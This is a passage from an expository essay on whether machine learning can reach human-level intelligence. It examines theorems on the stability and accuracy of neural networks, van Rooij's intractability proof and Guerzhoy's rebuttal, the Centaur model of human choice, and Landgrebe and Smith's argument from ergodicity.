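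The answer (0, 0) is within 0.004 of every solution, so two digits of accuracy are easy to achieve. To make two digits difficult, we can add problems with 0.02 in place of 0.002 and leave out the case where a and b are equal. An algorithm that keeps reading the digits of a and b will eventually find which is larger, but the difference can be so small that reading a fixed number of digits is not always enough. One digit of accuracy is still easy for these added problems, because (0, 0) is within 0.04 of the solution.

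Colbrook and colleagues checked the predicted limits by training two kinds of network on 8,000 samples of problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For K = 3, the errors were 0.0030 and 0.0026, both between 0.001 and 0.01. Increasing the inputs' precision from 10 to 30 binary digits did not reduce the errors.

This obstacle applies to any algorithm, not only to neural networks. A person who read the same digits of a and b could not tell which was larger either. Ordinary software also fails in this way. Bastounis and colleagues used the linear programming solver in MATLAB, a widely used package, to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1. The solution is (1, 0). With δ at about 15 billionths, two of the solver's three algorithms returned roughly (0, 1) and reported success.

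For many purposes this wrong answer would be good enough, since its sum is only about 15 billionths above the minimum. Many human tasks also allow two quite different replies that are almost equally good. In medical imaging, however, the solution is the picture, and a doctor needs the right one.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) gives a related theorem for classification. For many simple problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but any training procedure restricted to a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. An unstable network can change its answer completely after a tiny change to its input.

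### Stable networks for medical images

In image reconstruction, if two very different images produce almost the same measurements, a network that reconstructs both accurately must turn a tiny change in the measurements into a large change in the image, which makes it unstable. If the measurements are identical, no network can reconstruct both images, and one that treats them equally returns their average. Stability and accuracy therefore conflict unless something rules out one of the images.

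Colbrook and colleagues tested AUTOMAP, a published network for reconstructing MRI scans, by searching for small disturbances that would change its output as much as possible. The disturbances they found completely deformed the image of a brain. They also trained two U-nets, another common network design, on pictures of ellipses. The network trained on noise-free measurements was accurate but unstable. The other, trained on noisy measurements, was stable but almost entirely erased the small text "Can u see it?" when they added it to a picture.

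Serious errors also occur when no one has deliberately searched for disturbances that cause them. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* cites the radiologists who judged a 2020 MRI reconstruction competition run by Facebook and New York University. They found that one network had added a false blood vessel and others had turned abnormalities into normal-looking brain structures.

For a large class of images, Colbrook and colleagues can guarantee both stability and accuracy. The images must be nearly sparse in wavelets, as most natural images are, meaning that a sum of relatively few small, localised wave patterns reproduces them well. The scanner must also produce clearly different measurements for any two different sparse images. Suitable random measurements meet this condition with high probability, and their number needs to grow only a little faster than the number of patterns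 in the image.

Under these conditions, an algorithm can construct a stable network whose error, up to constant factors, is at most δ + e⁻ⁿ, where δ covers the noise and any departure from sparsity, and n is proportional to the number of layers. The layers carry out successive steps of a method for solving the minimisation problem. Colbrook and colleagues call these networks FIRENETs. In their tests, a FIRENET remained stable under disturbances at least as large as those that had caused AUTOMAP to fail, and it preserved the small text.

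The FIRENET guarantee depends on knowledge of images and scanners, but not of minds. It is consistent with the theorem about K digits because its condition on the measurements excludes the problems in which the solution jumps.

### Guarantees and human-level performance

People have no worst-case guarantee of accuracy either. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, one of which had an added picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice the gorilla. They were still competent radiologists, even though their mistake resembles that of the U-net that erased the text.

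Testing also cannot show that a person is free of such errors. Someone who met one random input every second for eighty years would see about 2.5 billion of them, and would have only about a one in five chance of meeting the spike that fills one cell in 10 billion. A person or a network with that flaw would probably seem perfect. The theorems therefore give strong reason to doubt that a trained network can be certified as reliable on every input, but only weak reason to doubt that it can match people's average performance.

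Average performance is not always enough, though, because it can matter which inputs a network gets wrong. Anyone trying to fool a face-recognition lock will search for inputs on which it fails, however rare they are. Distribution shift can also make rare inputs common. A change to an input too faint for a person to notice can alter a network's answer, so a network may match people on average and still fail on inputs they find easy. Human-level performance across all tasks would have to include tasks in which an opponent exploits such failures.

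More knowledge of the target could allow stronger guarantees, because the lower bounds assume the builder knows only that the target belongs to a broad class of networks. Where the target is human behaviour, a mechanistic model of cognition could provide that knowledge if it were precise enough to rule out spikes between the examples. But it would guarantee only that the network behaves as people do, including when they are wrong. To guarantee correct answers, the builder would need knowledge of the task itself, such as the knowledge of images and scanners used to build FIRENETs.

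## The claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot feasibly be learned

A trained network may do well on average even though nobody can guarantee its accuracy on every input. Van Rooij and colleagues make the much stronger claim that, however good the data, no feasible method can learn to behave as people do even slightly more often than random choice would. If they are right, the argument from universal approximation fails at its third premise, that training on data finds a suitable network.

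### Dr. Ingenia's task

Their thought experiment concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a system that behaves like people by learning from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia can draw records freely, and they contain no measurement errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation, so at least one algorithm with the right behaviour exists. They even allow that this algorithm may run quickly. Real engineers work with far messier data, so if Ingenia's task is infeasible, theirs should be too.

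The formal version of the task, AI-by-Learning, uses the following symbols. In the example, a description of a situation takes 100 bits, and there are eight possible replies, two of which a person might give.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Length of a situation's description, in bits | 100 |
| s | A situation | One string of 100 bits |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours | 8 replies |
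| Bₛ | The behaviours people may show in situation s | 2 of the 8 replies |
| D | The source of the pairs of situation and behaviour | Records of human replies |
| A | The algorithm that the learner finds | A program that picks a reply |
| K | The greatest length allowed for the program | The available memory |
| ε(n) | The required margin over chance | 1/n² = 0.0001 |
| δ(n) | The required probability that learning succeeds | 1/n² = 0.0001 |

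Given K and a way of drawing samples from D, the learner must find a program of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program behaves as a person might in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random choice, here 2/8 or 25 per cent. The margins ε(n) and δ(n) can be arbitrarily small, but they must shrink no faster than 1/n raised to some fixed power, so 1/n² is acceptable but 1/2ⁿ is not.

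This is a very low standard. With a margin of 1/n² and n = 100, the program must choose a suitable reply in 25.01 per cent of situations instead of 25 per cent, or one more in every 10,000. The learning method is also allowed to fail in 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. Nobody would call such a program human-like, let alone human-level, so a proof that even this is infeasible would also rule out learning human-level behaviour.

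### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on a problem that has no special connection to minds. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Someone promises that, for a given length k, one of two descriptions is true of the source:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right y for x.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

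With n = 100 and c = 0.1, the second term is about 10⁻¹⁹, so in the chance case every program of the allowed length does almost no better than guessing. The task is to determine which description is true.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, although the two cases are so different that one would expect it to be easy. His theorem depends on the unproven assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution, even by methods that use random choices.

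The difficulty is the search through possible programs, whereas in the no-free-lunch theorem it is a shortage of examples. Suppose k is 1,000 bits, so that there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs to consider. In the chance case, any given program fits 1,020 random examples with a probability of about 1/2¹⁰²⁰, so the probability that at least one program fits them all is less than one in 500,000. A computer could check whether any program fits by trying each one on these examples, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs. Van Rooij and colleagues count samples as well as time among the resources that would become astronomical, but 1,020 samples are enough in this example.

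### How the proof works

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists and both its margins are 1/n². One could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. With n = 100, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Treat each x as a situation and its y as the suitable behaviour. As there are only two possible behaviours, random choice is right 50 per cent of the time. Set the length limit K equal to k.
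2. Run the learner 46,000 times on samples from the source, and keep every program it returns.
3. Test each program on 10 billion new samples.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best program was right in more than 50.005 per cent of its tests, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run has at least a one in 10,000 chance of returning a program that is right at least 50.01 per cent of the time. Over 46,000 runs, the chance of getting at least one such program is about 99 per cent, and the tests are precise enough to detect it. In the chance case, no program of the allowed length is noticeably better than guessing, so almost certainly none of the returned programs passes the tests.

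The number of runs grows only as n² and the number of tests per program as n⁴. If the learner took polynomial time, the whole procedure would too. But Hirahara proved that no such procedure exists, so no such learner exists either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

The proof depends on the length limit. In the chance case, only programs of length at most k are sure to fail. A learner that could return longer programs might find one that beats chance on the same source, and the procedure would then give the wrong answer. In this form, the proof does not cover training a network much larger than the task requires, which engineers often do. A different design likewise removed the difficulty with Blum and Rivest's tiny network. However, the cryptographic result of Wies and colleagues shows that extra size does not make every function learnable.

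### The inference to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that all existing AI systems differ greatly from people, are wrong in exponentially many situations and miss even the theorem's low standard. They reason that every such system came either from a fast procedure or from a slow one that its builders cut short, and that neither can solve an intractable problem. They call these systems "decoys", which look like minds but would mislead anyone who studied them as models of cognition. They extend this conclusion to systems for single capacities such as language or reasoning, because these too must handle an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the capacities one at a time and then joining them would not help, because a fast way to build and join the parts would be a fast way to build the whole.

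Van Rooij and colleagues attribute the apparent success of such systems to lenient testing. Researchers tend to call a system good if it beats its predecessors, but accuracy is only meaningful relative to a particular measure and set of test items. Impressive abilities sometimes disappear when the measure changes. Stricter tests, for example of speech recognition or less common features of language, have repeatedly revealed differences between these systems and people. Van Rooij and colleagues expect this cycle of claims and refutations to continue.

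Many tests are too easy, but weak testing cannot explain success on the scale that the theorem supposedly rules out. Writing is a form of human behaviour. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the behaviour. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the token that a person actually wrote next. A model that picked tokens at random according to its own probabilities would therefore match the person at least 14 per cent of the time. Choosing uniformly at random from the model's roughly 32,000 tokens would match about 0.003 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem allows success in simple situations and excludes it only as situations become more complex, but then the theorem does not show that present systems fail.

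Van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion would not favour building a model of cognition into machines either, because Ingenia may use any method. They hold that nobody can automate creating or explaining minds. They want cognitive scientists to give up trying to remake the mind and instead use computation to formulate and test theories.

### Two meanings of D

The most important objection is that the symbol D stands for two different things, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original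 paper.

The mistake affects the second step of the procedure. A learner that works on human behaviour may not work on an artificial source of bits, so in the perfect case there is no guarantee that any of its 46,000 runs will succeed. The step is valid only if the learner works for every source, which is how the appendix to the original paper defines the learner. But under that definition, the theorem shows only that no fast learner can handle all efficiently sampleable sources. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable in this sense.

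He also shows that the same proof would lead to absurd conclusions. It doesn't depend on any facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by subject. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify these photographs, but neural networks have classified them well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which a program can do by adding up the pixel values and comparing the total with a threshold.

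Intractable problems often have easy special cases. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". SAT is NP-complete, but if no condition mentions more than two variables, the problem is called 2-SAT and is easy. The condition "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so one can pick a value for one variable, follow the consequences, and switch to the other value if they lead to a contradiction. A proof that SAT is intractable therefore would not imply that 2-SAT is. Similarly, for a proof about all sources of data to apply to human behaviour, human behaviour would have to be one of the hard cases.

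Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images they see have the layered structure of natural scenes. A learner whose inductive bias suits such structure could succeed even if a blind search would be infeasible. He does not claim to have shown that any learner has the right bias for all human behaviour.

### Defences and repairs

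Worst-case analysis is standard in learning theory. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, describe the usual model as requiring a learner to master every function in a class, on every distribution of examples. A builder needs such a learner only if the target could be any of those functions. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their idealised task is easier than the real one, and their assumptions about data and methods do make it easier. But letting D be any distribution makes it harder, so the real task could be easier than the idealised one.

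Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a procedure that provably finds the target in a realistic time. This is a good reply to companies that call human-level AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. But it does not show that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence, and people often succeed without such a proof, as Applegate and colleagues did with the travelling salesman problem. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not seem to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy's objection. Van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale in a table of mistakes for psychologists to avoid.

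A theorem about typical cases would be more relevant than one about the worst case. Hirahara and Nanashima prove a precise result of this kind in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*. They show that NP problems are hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program in a form of learning where no program has to fit the data perfectly. However, they average over mathematically defined collections of problems, so applying the result to people would require evidence that human behaviour resembles a typical member of such a collection.

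Someone could also try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow step-by-step instructions, so perhaps the records include the results of arbitrary computations. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They can do more with pen and paper, but then they write down intermediate steps. If the records include those steps, learning may become much easier, as it did with parity. If people use only well-known algorithms, the training data may contain the code for them.

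Leaving the steps out can make the task impossible for people as well as machines. Suppose a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random secret key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, neither a machine learner nor another person can predict the encrypted text, so human-level performance doesn't require predicting it. Repairing the proof would require identifying behaviour that people can produce from the information available to them, that no fast method can learn from realistic records, and that matters for matching people's abilities.

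Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, offers a counterargument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ. But both conclusions can be avoided, because intractability describes how the computation needed to solve a family of problems grows as their size increases without limit, whereas evolution had to produce only one kind of mind, of a fixed size, over billions of years. A family of problems can be intractable even if many of its members are easy, and overlooking this is also the flaw in the original proof.

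Evolution produced human-level intelligence without a model of cognition or any records of human behaviour to copy. Machine learning also need not rely only on such records. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. The Ingenia theorem concerns learning from examples of behaviour, so it does not directly cover this route to human-level performance.

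All that remains of the theorem is a condition on any successful learner. No fast method works for every source of data, so a fast method for learning human behaviour must use some structure specific to that behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour lacks the necessary structure. Guerzhoy gives examples of it, but he does not describe the whole structure mathematically or prove that it is enough to make learning feasible. He considers the lack of such a description a basic obstacle to any proof that human behaviour cannot feasibly be learned, because one cannot prove that a problem reduces to learning human behaviour without first defining that behaviour.

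### Centaur

Experiments can test whether a particular method finds usable structure in particular kinds of behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama 3.1, Meta's language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. In these experiments, more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, for example between gambles or between options whose rewards they had to learn. The extra training adjusted only newly added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals. They named the resulting model Centaur.

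The researchers held back the data of one participant in ten. For each of these people, the model had to predict every choice from the instructions and what had happened in the experiment so far, including the person's own earlier choices. The researchers compared it with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, such as formulas for how people weigh risks or learn from rewards. The last column of the table converts the average loss into the typical probability a model gave to the choice the person made.

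| Model | Average loss per choice | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Hand-built cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the hand-built models in all but one experiment. It also did better than the original Llama when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a two-option task, or used logic questions unlike anything in the extra training. So a system built without a mechanistic model of cognition predicted these choices better than models based on psychological theory. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the hand-built models are tiny and are meant to explain behaviour as well as predict it.

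Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues soon reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven, and that it would give reaction times of one millisecond when asked. These results suggest that Centaur's human-like choices do not come from human-like limits on memory and speed. They also show that Centaur can behave very differently from people outside the conditions of its training.

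Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether Centaur understands its tasks. In one test, they replaced the original instructions with an instruction to always choose the same letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It may have picked up regularities in the sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, that remain when the task changes. This would explain some of its advantage over models that represent only the task.

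Predicting a person's next choice also differs from producing a whole series of choices. Centaur predicts each choice from a record of the person's real behaviour up to that point, so its earlier errors don't carry forward. When it performs a task alone, each choice depends on its own earlier ones, and small deviations can add up. Binz and colleagues reported human-like patterns in some simulations of this kind, but Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found systematic differences from human data despite Centaur's accurate predictions. Their test is closer to what Ingenia wants, a system that behaves like people without relying on a record of someone's real behaviour.

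These criticisms count against Centaur as a model of the mind and as a stand-in for human participants, but they do not reduce its performance to chance, the only threshold that matters for the Ingenia theorem. But even a flawless Centaur could not refute the theorem, which concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as n increases without limit, because any experiment can test only up to some finite n.

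Suppose the fastest possible method of learning human behaviour took 2^(n/10,000) steps for situations that take n bits to describe. It would need about 1,000 steps for 100,000 bits and about 10³⁰ for a million. The problem would be intractable in the mathematical sense, but learning would be easy in every situation up to the smaller size. A proof of intractability alone therefore cannot show that learning fails at the sizes people deal with, which are limited because nobody takes in more than a finite amount of information in a lifetime. To find out whether learning becomes infeasible within that range, researchers would have to measure how much more data and computation a system needs to match people as situations become longer and more complicated.

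## The objection that intelligent behaviour is not a fixed function

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from a fixed source, and argue that no fast method can learn it. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny that there is a fixed source. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The second edition (2025) has the same core argument. In October 2026 they defended it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* against replies that appeal to approximation theorems, physics and test scores.

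### The argument in premises

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system, either by writing down equations or by training a network.
4. Therefore no machine will have general intelligence.

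Landgrebe and Smith call something a "logic system" if explicit equations capture its behaviour, however long the equations are. A language model with billions of parameters is therefore a logic system, complicated but not complex in their sense. A complex system takes in energy from outside, gains and loses parts, and changes the way its parts interact. Small differences in its present state can also lead to large differences later.

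Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that the book also describes complex systems as impossible to model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is part of what "complex system" means, premise 3 is true by definition. But premise 2 then needs evidence that the brain's intelligence, and not just its chemistry, cannot be modelled that well.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) count a trained network as a model, even though nobody builds it by hand. They call training "implicit mathematics" because it turns data into a gigantic equation. They accept that the result can be very convincing on material similar to the training data, but on other material they expect errors such as wrong dates of birth, invented journal articles and invented "entire valleys in Switzerland". In their view, a machine can at best emulate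 part of the mind, as a weather forecast emulates part of the weather.

The three premises do not imply the conclusion on their own, because a machine might be intelligent without containing a model of the system that makes people intelligent. The 2022 book therefore adds a premise, which Rapaport quotes, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the "human neurocognitive system" in software, and that this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. This requirement is stricter than requiring a mechanistic model of cognition, because the model must also cover the physical workings of the brain. Anyone who expects machine learning to succeed without a model of cognition rejects this premise, so it needs separate support.

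An earlier version of the argument concerns behaviour rather than the brain. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that the behaviour in human dialogues cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model. Since artificial general intelligence would have to emulate this dialogue, they concluded that it cannot exist. Because this version is about behaviour, it directly contradicts what people hope to achieve with machine learning.

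The main support for this objection is the variety of human conversation. According to the 2022 book, nobody could even begin to collect the data that a network would need to respond appropriately to any given conversation. Almost every long conversation is new, but so is almost every image of a handwritten digit, and trained networks read new digits well because these share structure with old ones. The number of possible conversations does not show whether new conversations share enough structure with old ones for a network to respond appropriately.

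### A stable target

*Why machines will still not rule the world* lists three restrictions on the universal approximation theorem. It does not show that training will find a suitable network. It covers only fixed functions on closed, bounded regions, whereas natural systems have open and shifting domains. It also assumes that the target function exists as a stable mapping. The third restriction is the most far-reaching, because without a stable target a network would have nothing to approximate.

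A fixed function can describe behaviour that changes over time if its input includes evidence of the change. Someone who heard "that film was sick" in 1960 would have taken it as criticism, while many people today would take it as praise, so the function from the sentence alone to its meaning has changed. If the input also includes conversations from the time in which people use the word, one fixed function can return "criticism" for 1960 and "praise" for today. A network with fixed parameters can in principle compute such a function, because it can carry out a learning algorithm on examples in its input. This fails only if the change leaves no trace in the input, in which case a person with the same information would also fail.

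Landgrebe and Smith express their doubt in terms of training error, which they call empirical risk. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, and a measure of error ℓ, it is

R̂(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]/n.

The true risk R(f) is the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) on new cases. A low empirical risk is good evidence of a low true risk only if the training examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human intelligence, because the processes involved are non-ergodic.

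### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if the long-run average along a single history equals the average over all possible histories. For a quantity X(t) that changes over time, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average over all histories. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, every molecule eventually spends the same share of its time in each part of the bottle. Following one molecule for long enough therefore gives the same average position as a snapshot of all of them. Landgrebe and Smith add that the motion becomes non-ergodic if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

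Their numerical example comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The mean factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original wealth. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. The table shows what happens to players who start with $100.

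| Rounds | Mean over all possible histories | Player with equal numbers of wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than at the start, and only about one in 100 has reached the mean. A few very large fortunes account for the high average. Someone who judged the gamble by that average would expect to get rich but would probably lose nearly everything.

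### Whether non-ergodicity prevents learning

The gamble is nevertheless easy to learn. Each round multiplies wealth by a factor drawn according to the same rule, and the logarithms of these factors form an ergodic process with an average of about −0.053. An observer of a single history has a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing both factors within ten rounds. A longer history also shows how often each factor occurs, which lets the observer calculate the probability of any level of wealth after any number of rounds.

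Whether non-ergodicity produces distribution shift can depend on what the learner takes as its input and output. When a player's wealth falls to 52 cents, there is a distribution shift for a network trained to predict wealth in dollars from histories between $50 and $200, but not for one that predicts the next factor.

Some non-ergodic processes involve no distribution shift under any obvious description. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in any one history is 90 or 10 per cent, while the average over all histories is 50 per cent. A learner trained on many such histories can nearly always identify the coin in a new history after ten tosses, and can then predict each toss with 90 per cent accuracy.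 There is no shift, because the new histories come from the same bag. Distribution shift can also occur without non-ergodicity, as when a digit reader trained on plain 7s is given 7s with a bar through the stem.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* treats a difference between the training and deployment distributions as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but gives no proof, and the coins are a counterexample. The argument needs the stronger assumption that the rules of human life change in ways that cannot be predicted at all from the past. Even then, the paper concludes only that a low training error provides "no guarantee" of future performance, and a system can perform well without a guarantee, as people do.

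Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection. They accept that Peters's gamble has a regular description, but argue that real complex systems differ because they lack the necessary recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the absence of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. It is hard to believe that human behaviour in general lacks such patterns. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and Centaur did the same for people's choices in psychological experiments. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right. It would be more defensible to claim that the patterns do not cover everything intelligence requires, but that claim needs to be tested by experiment and does not follow from the definition of ergodicity.

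### What brains have

People also learn from finite histories in a non-ergodic world. A ten-year-old has lived through only one sequence of events, and the coming years will differ from it. If that made past experience useless, children could not learn either.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. As strict materialists, they attribute it to the brain itself being a complex system, whereas a computer is a logic system that only executes models. They also hold that much human skill is practical and unconscious, so nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it.

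This answer gives a difference between brains and computers without explaining why it matters for performance. Simon (2024) remarks in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that a hurricane is also complex and chaotic, yet it does not cope well or last long. Something about how the brain is organised must account for its success, and Landgrebe and Smith do not identify any feature of that organisation that a computer could not match. The lack of recorded data on practical skills is a real difficulty, but a robot can produce such data by trying a movement and measuring the result.

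Evolution also makes "without any preparation" misleading. Over millions of generations, animals that handled new situations badly left fewer descendants, and this selection shaped the brain. The world in which it happened was non-ergodic too, yet the resulting abilities still help people handle situations that none of their ancestors met. Experience of a non-ergodic world can therefore be useful in new conditions. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution produced an organism and not a model, but their objection would then be about what computers are and would no longer depend on ergodicity.

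Simon finds an ambiguity in the idea that people "cope" with complex systems. Coping might mean doing as well as they would with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, but people do not cope in that sense. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. They do cope if the word means only getting by with such rules of thumb. But a computer can also follow rules of thumb, and it does not need an adequate model of the weather to pack an umbrella.

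The book also argues, without depending on data, that a program running on a computer is always a process of a logic system and so can model only logic systems. Simon answers with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. In general, one has to run the program to find out what it will do, so a logic system can behave in ways that are very hard to predict. This does not make the computer a complex system, but human-level performance requires only suitable behaviour.

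### Functional equivalence

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, rejects the premise that a machine must emulate the brain. He says the goal is to create something functionally equivalent to the brain. He distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces how the system does it. He thinks simulation is enough for general intelligence.

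There is also no standard brain to copy, because people differ widely in ability. A machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Simon makes a similar point with hurricanes. Forecasters cannot predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, a system could think as well as people do without predicting what any particular person will decide.

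Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot": that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method is possible. He thinks the book asserts the second but supports only the first. The halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop, has been proved unsolvable, because assuming that a program can do this leads to a contradiction. The book mentions that proof but contains nothing comparable about intelligence. It argues instead that success would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus, and cites leading physicists who ruled such a discovery out. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined the calculus either.

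Rapaport also objects to the book's standard of accuracy. The book requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers don't meet that standard. He would compare the total number of serious accidents instead. The book also faults machines for missing puns and for answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but he notes that people sometimes do these things too.

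Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument requires perfection. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot masters a new situation. This is a fair correction, but they still assume that a builder has to model how the parrot does it. Their own definition of an adequate model, as Simon quotes it, doesn't require this. Under that definition, a model is adequate if someone can use it to build a device that meets a given set of requirements, and deviations from reality don't matter if they are irrelevant to those requirements. If the requirement is to do human tasks as well as people do, an adequate model need not resemble the brain at all. The question in dispute is then whether training can produce such a model.

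Rapaport's reply does not show that machine learning alone will succeed. He thinks statistical learning is probably not enough and recommends combining it with explicit programs for reasoning and common sense. He concludes only that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved such work hopeless.

### The argument that physics is computable

Some of their opponents argue from physics that a computer could do anything a brain does. The Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Ordinary Turing machines cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer.

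On this argument, the brain is a finitely realizable physical system whose state changes according to physical laws. For an isolated quantum system, these laws take the form U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy and U(t) turns its initial state into its state at time t. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as desired, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing what a brain does.

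*Why machines will still not rule the world* raises three objections. First, the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Second, even if it is true, simulating a brain requires H and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment.

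The objection about measurement is convincing when applied to copying a brain. Describing a general quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Landgrebe and Smith claim only that nobody can obtain the equations and data needed to compute the brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. But machine learning does not try to obtain those equations and data. It starts from examples of behaviour or rewards for success, which are much easier to collect than the positions of particles.

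The objection about a single trajectory is weak because a person's life is also a single trajectory, and people cannot predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a competent engineer, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would do what that engineer does, and so would perform at a human level in engineering.

Deutsch's principle therefore gives little support to either side. If it is true, thinking is not beyond computation. But like a universal approximation theorem, it does not provide a program that thinks or show that anyone can find one.

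### Puzzles for reasoning models

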